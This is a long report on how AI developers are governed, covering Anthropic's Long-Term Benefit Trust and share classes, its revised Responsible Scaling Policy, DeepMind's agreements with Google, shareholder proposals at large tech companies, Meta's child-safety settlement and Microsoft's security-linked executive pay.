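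The delay in listing has advantages and disadvantages for safety. OpenAI can hold back a model or pause a training run without an immediate fall in its share price. But it does not yet have to disclose its risks and finances as a listed company must. Stockholders also need a 2% stake, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, to sue over the balancing duty. After a listing, a stake worth $2 million would be enough.

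## Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic designed the main restraints on its managers itself. It has never been a charity, so no attorney general could attach conditions when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors what Anthropic called "legal latitude" to weigh the public benefit against stockholders' returns. But directors elected by investors would have had little reason to use that latitude, so in 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock and elect part of the board.

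The trust's lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". By the time of the listing, the trust governed a company worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. The founders had just given themselves new voting powers that limit the trust.

### The trustees

The trust has room for five trustees. Anthropic says that when one leaves, the others choose a successor in consultation with the company. KSL reports that the chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Parallax states that trustees draw no salary, but it is a personal blog and therefore weak evidence. If it is right, trustees have no financial reason either to please the company or to spend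 long hours examining it.

Less is known about what information the trustees may see. *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, describes their right to request outside review of the company's risk reports. The directors the trust elects learn more than the trustees do, because they sit on the board. Two directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's account of the committee does not mention a power to stop releases, which OpenAI's safety committee has.

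The trust gained its powers over the board in stages and was slow to use them. Longterm Wiki, which relies on a machine's reading of the old charter, dates the last stage to November 2024. Kingston noted in a forum discussion of the trust that its appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan. The trust therefore seems to have had the right to choose most of the board for about 17 months without fully using it.

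### Five kinds of share

Before the listing, Anthropic reorganised its stock, largely separating ownership of the company from control of it. NDTV Profit describes the five classes of shares in the prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, adds details from a close reading of the October version.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
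| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The trust, which has a single share | No | Elects and removes the directors who form a majority of the board |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders, which has a single share | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain special matters |

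The Class F percentage is fixed, so if Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, each public investor's vote would shrink but the founders would still have 50.1%. Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but these generally turn into Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a pension fund that bought them could vote. According to thezvi, Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity.

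### Electing the directors

Under the terms of Anthropic's public filing, the board has seven seats, four of which are Class T seats. The trust fills three of these alone, but for the fourth it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Press accounts therefore differ on how many directors the trust elects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, based on a September draft of the prospectus, counted four. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on the public filing, counted three, plus one whom the trust nominates.

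The five trustees elect a director to each of the three seats by deciding among themselves and voting their one Class T share. No investor, founder or employee has a vote. The trust can remove a director in the same way. If the trustees thought a director had ignored a serious danger in a model, they could replace that director without persuading anyone at the company.

The trust nominates the fourth Class T director, but it needs the committee's consent to appoint or later remove that person. Suppose the three directors the trust elects alone want to halt a release, and the three from the founders' side of the board want to go ahead. The fourth Class T director then decides. If the seat were empty because the committee had refused every candidate, the vote would be tied at three each. A tied motion to halt the release would normally fail, so management could release the model.

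Nasdaq's rules help explain how the founders' committee got this power. An exchange usually expects a listed company to have independent directors on its nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", one where a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. KSL reports that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is Anthropic's president, a founder, and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust's power over the board thus allowed the company to set up a committee that can block one of the trust's choices.

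Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studies mission guardians, said in DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority, though they don't "fundamentally change the governance of the company". This seems about right for ordinary business, since a director acceptable to both sides may be a good choice for the deciding seat. But the trust matters most when it disagrees with the founders about a dangerous model, and then the seat it lost could decide the outcome.

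Public investors vote for the other three directors, but the founders can outvote them. The September draft named Dario and Daniela Amodei for two of these seats. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the Class A shares carry 49.9%. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to cast the entire Class F vote. Four founders can therefore elect a director even if every Class A vote goes to someone else. Going by the shareholdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, any four founders own roughly 7% of the company.

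The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive and would have to rely on the board, where four votes are needed. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The new structure makes his assurance more credible, which would comfort an investor who feared a sudden dismissal but not someone who wanted the trust to be able to remove a reckless chief executive.

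### Overriding the trust

Stockholders have always had some power over the trust. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of them could change it without the trustees' agreement. The lawyers who drew it up explained that the required majority would increase over time, because commitment would be more necessary as the technology became more powerful. Longterm Wiki puts one of the later thresholds at 85% of the voting power, so holders of slightly more than 15% could have blocked a change. Another way to change the trust required 75% of the founders' voting common stock.

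AI Lab Watch, a website critical of the large developers, saw this as reason to doubt that the trust had any real power. Anthropic had not published the details or ever shown that the trust could do anything stockholders opposed. Fried and Idan Reiter viewed the same provision more favourably. Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, mainly because a supermajority of investors can end the trust. Presumably, they reason from the Ben & Jerry's case that investors who can lawfully remove a guardian are less likely to abandon the company or fight the guardian by other means.

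After the listing, the power to override the trust lies mainly with people inside the company. By thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If the trust replaced three directors to stop a release, and the fourth Class T director supported the new ones, the founders would lack a majority on the board. Four founders could direct the Class F share to vote for changing the trust's powers, but they would also need support from the Class E shares. Employees who had pledged a great deal of stock to charity would have most of those votes.

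This is close to the coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when the staff sided with their chief executive. Anthropic's staff could vote instead of threatening to resign, so the company would be less likely to fall apart, but the trust could still lose a dispute if the founders and staff agreed. The trust would be in a stronger position if the two groups split, which is conceivable because some Anthropic employees have called for slower training of new models.

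### Investors who cannot vote

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with non-voting shares equal to 14.6% of the company's stock. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* takes this figure from the final prospectus, dated 18 November. Google bought another $10 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering, in a $26 billion sale to seven companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. None of these companies can elect a director with these shares.

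They have commercial leverage instead, because several of them also supply the computing power on which Anthropic trains and runs its models.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
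| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |

Anthropic has committed about $900.9 billion across all its agreements, or 11 years of revenue at October's rate of $81 billion a year. Most of the big cloud contracts can't be cancelled. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

These contracts put pressure on safety decisions even if no supplier makes a threat. The minimum payments to Google and Amazon alone, spread evenly over the contracts' terms, come to about $28 billion a year, roughly a third of October's revenue rate. If directors held back a major model for a year, Anthropic would lose the revenue it expected from the model and still owe the payments, so the board has less freedom to slow down than its voting rights suggest.

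An explicit threat is less plausible. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing to force a release, it would endanger a stake worth about $160 billion at the offer price and a contract worth at least $110 billion. Anthropic could also shift some work to its other suppliers. The danger is greater if Anthropic needs more chips than it has ordered, as thezvi expects. A supplier without enough chips for all its customers can then decide who waits, and Google also develops models that compete with Anthropic's.

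Investors also have less leverage from withholding money than they once did. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in July Amazon had $15 billion left on a funding arrangement that expires 30 months after an event such as a listing. But Anthropic held $131.65 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share of the public offering brought in about $79 billion more before fees. It can do without Amazon's $15 billion, at least until the chip bills for the next few years fall due.

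The listing also made it much easier for smaller investors to sue over the directors' balancing duty. They now need $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Before, they needed 2% of the stock, which was worth more than $19 billion at Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion. Since directors can satisfy the duty easily, the right to sue is more useful for the documents a case might reveal than for the chance of winning.

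### Early backers, pledges and pay

Some of Anthropic's first investors cared about the dangers of AI before the subject was profitable. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on those dangers, took part in the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Tallinn among those who could profit from the listing. Such early backers hold ordinary stock, so they are now among the 49.9% who can be outvoted on general matters.

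An investor's motives may matter little in the long run, because the stake can pass to buyers who have no obligation to share them. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had said he wanted to use his wealth to reduce threats to humanity's future, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early investor that had acquired about 8% of Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

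The founders have tried to show that they are not motivated by money. All seven pledged in the prospectus to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. Each holds roughly 243 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so each would keep about $4 billion. The company has separately pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which will hold Class N shares and won't vote.

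The pledges reduce the founders' personal gain from a higher share price by four-fifths, but the founders still have reasons to want a higher price. A founder who cares about the charities would want them to have more money, and may value those billions as much as personal wealth. OpenAI's nonprofit had a similar interest in extreme success when it was due to receive everything above the profit caps. Anthropic's founders also have to keep much of their stock for now, because a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC.

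Salaries and annual awards matter little next to these holdings. The Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and that Daniela Amodei received $16.4 million. The article does not mention any pay that depended on safety. A safety bonus would probably make little difference unless it were large enough to offset the gain from a successful release. If the share price rose by 10%, the fifth of the stock that Dario Amodei means to keep would gain about $400 million, or 22 times his 2025 pay.

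In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, this pattern of pay makes sense if managers care more about safety than their company does. The pledges cost money, so they are some evidence that Anthropic's founders do. But they are evidence of generosity in general, and a founder could give away 80% of a fortune and still misjudge how dangerous a model is.

### The revised Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made its best-known safety promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which its board could rewrite. The policy, first published in 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment if a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place, and to wait until they were, regardless of what other developers did.

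On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that unconditional promise. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic instead promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It would consider delaying development mainly if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

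One reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

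The argument about rivals is coherent, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. By the time Anthropic withdrew the promise, it had more to lose by keeping it. A promise to stop regardless of what competitors do is useful because it binds the company when it has a lot to lose by stopping, and that moment was getting closer. An investor or employee who had relied on the promise had no way to enforce it.

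A better argument for the change is that the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models were below them. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results, and crossing a threshold would have forced it to stop. Parallax argues that this encouraged the company to misreport how close it was. A company that can admit to a danger without having to halt may report it more candidly. This helps only if someone who reads the reports can act on them, which the old policy's automatic pause was meant to make unnecessary.

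Under earlier versions of the policy, the board consulted the trust before approving changes but did not need its agreement. The February revision came seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority. The appointees have since had time to press for the old promise, but the company has not returned to it. In thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow the development of the most advanced models only as part of an industry-wide effort.

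California's Senate Bill 53 allows a large developer to change its safety framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days of any material change. A court can hold the company to the framework in force at the time, but not to an earlier version.

Terms in a charter can change too, but they are harder to alter because an amendment generally needs a stockholder vote as well as the board's approval. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic's charter originally described its purpose as the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity. Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. If Anthropic had put the promise to pause in its charter, it could still have removed the promise, but only after winning a vote.

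### Shielded from the market, but answerable to whom?

Anthropic's defenders can point to decisions that cost it money. In early 2026 the US Department of War suggested it might use emergency powers to make the company lift its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic kept the limits, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. A board worried mainly about short-term revenue might have given in to the department.

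Other examples are weaker. Anthropic cites its choice not to build image and video generators, which it says left more computing power for research and safety, but this also left more for its most profitable products. Restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, was more clearly a sacrifice, although a cyberattack using the model would also have hurt the company.

The new share structure makes it easier to keep making such decisions. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasts it with Twitter in 2022. Elon Musk's offer was so far above the company's value that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer, and no bidder could vote them out. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, expects the company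 to choose safety over money and thinks this may deter some investors.

The market can still influence the company through its staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and it allowed directors, officers and current and former staff other than the founders to sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading. Many of them now have wealth that depends on a publicly quoted share price. An employee who would have backed a long pause when the stock was hard to sell may find that harder to support when a fall in the price could cost them a house.

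Glenn Davis, who runs the Council of Institutional Investors, a group representing pension funds, objects that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves." Davis is concerned for shareholders, but the objection is at least as strong for someone a model could harm. Such a person can't vote, can't sue under the public benefit statute, and depends on the trust to restrain the founders.

Protection from investors also doesn't protect Anthropic from competition, which may be the greater pressure. According to thezvi, Anthropic's central business plan is to use its models to develop better models faster, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Founders who sincerely believe that can take large risks even without pressure from shareholders. Aghion and Bolton's theory favours giving control to a founder who cares about safety, but it assumes that the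 founder knows which models are dangerous. Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together since 2021, so they may share assumptions and could all make the same mistake.

Their control is not permanent, because the Class F share begins to lose its power when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, and the Class E shares expire with it. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace it all at once. The trust will have more influence than at any time since the listing. By then its members will have been choosing their own successors for years, and their knowledge of AI will matter more. To thezvi, the present trust looks capable of governing a company but not of judging whether an AI system is safe.

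## DeepMind's terms with Google, and shareholder votes at listed AI companies

Anthropic's founders kept control of their company by holding a majority of its votes. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sold their company to Google in January 2014 and relied on promises instead. They did not have to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games, Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine investigation. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, spent much of 2013 negotiating a deal that would give the laboratory Google's money and computing power without giving up control.

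### What Google promised

Google paid about $600 million for DeepMind and agreed to set up an ethics board, as Hustad reported in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. DeepMind's founders also got Google to promise not to use their technology for weapons or surveillance.

Another term stayed secret for five years. According to a person familiar with the deal, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. It gave the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind created. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on that board.

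| Term | Who could enforce it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| An ethics board | Nobody outside the two companies, since its membership was secret | Hassabis said in 2016 that it had convened; by 2021 the plan was for a board of mostly Google executives to review DeepMind's work |
| The board's control of AGI technology | Whoever signed the agreement | There is no public sign that anyone has used it |
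| No weapons or surveillance | DeepMind, if the promise was in a contract | Google published a similar pledge in 2018 and dropped it in February 2025 |
| Operating separately from Google | Unclear; DeepMind's staff could threaten to leave | Google took over the health division in 2018, refused DeepMind more independence in 2021 and merged it with Google Brain, another research group, in 2023 |
| Limits on patient data, in DeepMind's contracts with hospitals | The hospitals | DeepMind said the limits still applied after Google took over the division |

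The Guardian asked several times over three years who sat on the ethics board and what it did. Hassabis gave the only on-the-record answer, describing it as an internal board that discussed confidential matters. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Google was keeping its promise.

The Review Agreement was a contract between Google and a company it owned. A sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, so Google could have removed DeepMind's directors if they had tried to sue. The founders may have had rights under the agreement, which neither company has published. The founders also had money at stake. Hodson puts Hassabis's stock at around £100 million, and a source said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment. The agreement would matter only once DeepMind had created AGI, which is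 as hard to establish here as in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

DeepMind set up a health division in 2016, and by the end of 2017 it had agreements with four large British hospitals, some of them for an app that warned doctors when a patient was getting worse. It also appointed an independent panel to review the division's work. When Google absorbed the division, DeepMind told MIT Technology Review that the hospitals would still control their patients' data under the existing contracts (*Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*). Google later disbanded the panel, but it could not cancel the hospitals' rights so easily, because the hospitals were separate organisations that could take it to court.

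DeepMind's founders had some informal power. Many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google wanted them at DeepMind rather than at a competitor. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of leverage in 2023. But DeepMind depended on Google's money, having lost £282 million in 2017.

For years the founders negotiated for more independence. The Verge Today, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says they suggested a nonprofit legal structure because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) says they also proposed a partial spin-out. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. It had already bought DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so it had little reason to agree. The founders had much more leverage in 2013, when Google needed their consent to buy the company.

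### How shareholders press a listed company

Alphabet's shareholders are among the few outsiders who still have a formal say over DeepMind. Under Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), someone who has held at least $2,000 of a company's stock for three years can submit a proposal for its annual meeting. If the proposal is eligible, the company must include it in the proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before they vote. This saves the shareholder the cost of a separate mailing, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains.

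Large funds vote at thousands of meetings a year, and many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers such as Glass Lewis and ISS. Most shareholder proposals are advisory, so a board can legally ignore one that wins a majority, though its directors then risk losing votes at the next election.

Shareholders also press companies in private. Before its 2026 meeting, Meta met more than 50 shareholders who together held 40% of its shares, and AI and youth safety were among the topics, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Such talks can produce concessions without a vote. In September 2026 Microsoft agreed with Paul Chesser, a conservative activist, to leave its thresholds for filing shareholder proposals unchanged for another year, whatever the SEC did, according to Reuters's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). The agreement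 requires little of Microsoft and is easy to verify.

The table lists some AI-related proposals. Most of the figures come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) and Microsoft (2025).

| Company and year | Request | Votes in favour | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | About 21% | Board opposed it |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Three proposals on AI risks | All failed | Board cited existing safeguards |
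| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether its human rights checks work | 26.3% | Board opposed it, and opposes a similar one in 2026 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on the data used for AI | 13.4% | Board opposed it |
| Amazon, 2025 and 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 20.1%, then 18.4% | Board opposed it |
| Alphabet, 2025 and 2026 | Report on the data used for AI | 12.4%, then 12.3% | Board opposed it |
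| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | Board opposed it; it had created a risk committee in October 2025 |
| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | Report on the data used for AI | 9.9%, then 10.2% | Board opposed it |
| Meta, 2026 | Study linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | Board opposed it |

Average support for shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, while the number of proposals grew. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. That would explain why so few investors voted to tell Alphabet's board which committee should oversee AI.

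The human rights proposal at Microsoft did better because it concerned a specific controversy. GeekWire noted that it followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. A similar proposal is on the ballot for 8 December 2026. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the filers were a Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders, who together held more than $300 million of stock, almost four times as much as the previous year's filers.

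None of the proposals in the table asks a company to delay a model or to let outsiders test it for catastrophic risks.

### When a founder holds most of the votes

Suppose an insider with 61% of the votes opposes a proposal, and 20% of all votes support it. The other shareholders have only 39% of the votes, so 51% of their votes (20 ÷ 39) were in favour, and the proposal still fails. In general, if everyone votes,

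support among other shareholders = overall support ÷ (1 − the insider's share of the votes)

According to Glass Lewis, Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.9% at Alphabet. The founders own less than a fifth of each company's economic value, but their special shares carry ten votes each.

| Proposal in 2026 | Overall support | Support among others, by the formula | Support among others, from the votes cast |
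|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 68% | 85% |
| Meta: report on AI data | 10.2% | 26% | 33% |
| Meta: child safety and pay | 3.4% | 9% | 11% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.2% | 66% | 96% (estimate) |
| Alphabet: report on AI data | 12.3% | 26% | – |

The last column is higher mainly because many outside shareholders do not vote. For Meta, *Meta AGM Results* subtracts Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from the actual count. His votes were about 69% of that count, so a proposal he opposed could have won at most 31% of the votes cast. The Alphabet estimate, from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), leaves out all the ten-vote shares, including any not held by Page and Brin. At Anthropic too, the founders' narrow majority on general matters can defeat a proposal that every public shareholder supports.

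Founder control explains why Meta and Alphabet still have unequal voting rights, but not why the AI proposals failed. Even excluding Zuckerberg's votes, only a third of the votes at Meta favoured the report on AI data. Similar requests failed at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder has a majority of the votes.

The founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. Under the current rule, a company may leave out a proposal if a similar one recently won less than 5% of the vote, or less than 15% if shareholders have voted on the subject twice in five years. The founders' votes count toward these totals, so Meta could exclude both the child-safety proposal and the one on AI data next year, although the second won a third of the outside votes.

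Outside shareholders have no more power over who sits on Meta's board. John Elkann won re-election in 2026 with 82.7% of the vote, but would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes. Elkann had missed more meetings than most directors, which may be why so many shareholders opposed him.

### Keeping proposals off the ballot

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed that the rules allowed it. On 17 November 2025 the staff stopped answering most of these requests, citing a lack of time and resources after a government shutdown. To get a letter saying the staff had no objection, a company then only had to declare that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, according to Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025). Skadden's *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder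 Proposal Process* (2026) reports that the staff have since stopped issuing those letters too. Companies must still give the SEC and the shareholder their reasons. A shareholder who disagrees can sue, but that costs far more than writing a proposal.

Amazon's ballots suggest that the staff's review mattered. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, without the review, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote. Alphabet tried to exclude one proposal that year and Meta none. The founders of both companies can defeat any proposal, so the companies have less reason to risk a lawsuit by excluding one. Across the market, shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season*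 (2026).

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Whether a company had to print a shareholder's proposal would then depend on state law and the company's charter and bylaws. If these did not require it, the shareholder could still raise the matter at the meeting but would generally have to pay to send materials to the other shareholders.

The SEC mainly argues that Congress never gave it the power to make such a rule, because shareholders' rights to put matters to a vote come from state law. The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) adds that the agency thinks the rule has discouraged states from developing their own laws. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, had already objected that the milder change of November 2025 "hands companies a hall pass to do whatever they want", as Grogan-Fenn (2025) reported in *SEC Hands Companies Power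 to Exclude Shareholder Proposals, Sparking Investor Backlash*.

The SEC also wants to end the notices in which shareholders publish their arguments before a vote (SEC, 2026). Investor Advocates for Social Justice used one in October to argue for the human rights proposal at Microsoft. If the SEC adopts these changes, shareholders in newly listed developers such as Anthropic may never have the rights that Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders have used.

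### Meta's child-safety settlement

In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on whether the board should study linking senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) argued for the study. According to the supporting statement in PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, nine countries and 12 American states had restricted young people's use of social media or were considering doing so. The board had also opposed a child safety proposal on the 2025 ballot, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary*.

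Three months after the 2026 vote, Meta agreed to change its products to settle a case brought by a coalition of 51 attorneys general. The coalition had accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the harm. The two sides announced the settlement eight days after the trial began on 18 August. Scientific American reported that Meta denied wrongdoing.

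The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms, which needed court approval. Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. Spread evenly, the maximum is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and be blocked between midnight and 6am, and only a parent could lift either restriction. An independent auditor would have wide access to information and could take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

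The auditor can verify most of these terms. For example, it can check whether the app stops working for a 15-year-old at midnight without measuring the teenager's mental health. But Meta must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, a proxy metric it could meet with quick, unhelpful replies.

Under the settlement, Meta accepts some restrictions whatever its rivals do, and stricter ones if other social media platforms accept similar terms. In that case, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10pm to 7am. An agreement between AI developers and a regulator could work the same way, with each developer accepting certain precautions at once and a slower pace of releases once the others had agreed to it.

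New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thought the settlement did not go as far as what his state had secured, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. New Mexico had already won a jury verdict against Meta. Florida also stayed out of the settlement, and its attorney general called the payment "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

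The shareholders who raised child safety identified a real risk to the company, but there is little reason to think they brought about the settlement. California filed its lawsuit in 2023, and Meta settled during a trial it could have lost. Some investors may have doubted that anyone could measure child safety well enough to base pay on it, so the 3.4% vote does not show that they thought the issue unimportant.

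### Whether requests for reports change conduct

Large funds mostly ask AI companies for good governance in general terms. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil wealth, set out its expectations in a 2023 paper, *Responsible artificial intelligence*. The fund wants boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to be open about how they use it and to manage its risks to people, society and the business. A company can satisfy much of this with a committee and a policy document, and the fund would struggle to show that either was inadequate.

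Such a fund also cannot do much by itself at a company with a controlling founder. If it held 2% of the shares that Meta's outside investors own, it would have less than 1% of the votes. Selling the shares would not help either, since another investor would buy them and might care less about safety.

The boards of Alphabet and Meta both reorganised their oversight of risk in 2025, after several years of shareholder proposals. Shareholders may have had some influence, but both companies also had to consider regulators, lawsuits and their rapidly growing AI spending. The causes are easier to identify at Microsoft, which cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025 after newspapers reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. Shareholders did not vote on the human rights proposals until December. Press coverage and protests, including by Microsoft's own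 staff, probably influenced the decision more than the coming vote did.

A published report can still be useful, because it gives regulators a claim to check against the company's records, as in California's case against OpenAI. The company therefore has a reason either to take the precautions it describes or to describe them vaguely. A shareholder proposal that asked for specific facts, such as how many of a developer's internal tests ran without monitoring in the past year, would make it harder for the company to be vague.

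## Microsoft's security-linked pay and the record of safety bonuses elsewhere

Meta's shareholders voted in 2026 against studying a link between executives' pay and child safety. Microsoft has tied its executives' pay to cybersecurity since July 2024. This is the closest thing to a safety bonus that any large AI company is known to offer, but security is a narrower goal than AI safety and easier to measure. A developer with perfect security might still release a model that helps its customers build weapons.

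### How security entered the bonus

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and read the mail of senior American officials. The State Department, one of the affected customers, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 2 April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft had given security too little priority, as VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft* recounts. A month later, Microsoft announced that it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to progress in security.

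The change came too late for the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for that year shows that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, qualified for a cash bonus of $10.66 million. The directors rated the non-financial part of his work at 152% of target. Nadella asked them to depart from the formula and pay him less because he felt accountable for how quickly the company had responded to security threats. They paid him $5.2 million. The other four executives whose pay Microsoft disclosed received their full bonuses.

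Starting in fiscal 2025, security made up 10% of Nadella's target bonus and about 17% of the other top executives' target bonuses. Nadella's target was $7.5 million and he received $9.56 million. Microsoft published the scores behind his bonus, and each non-financial score could be as high as 200%.

| Part of the bonus | Weight | Score | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6.14 million |
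| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20 million |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16 million |

Nadella's cash bonus rose to $10.3 million for fiscal 2026, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. If his target and the weights stayed the same, security contributed at most $1.5 million of that. His total pay fell by about $6 million to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the fall to weaker Xbox gaming revenue.

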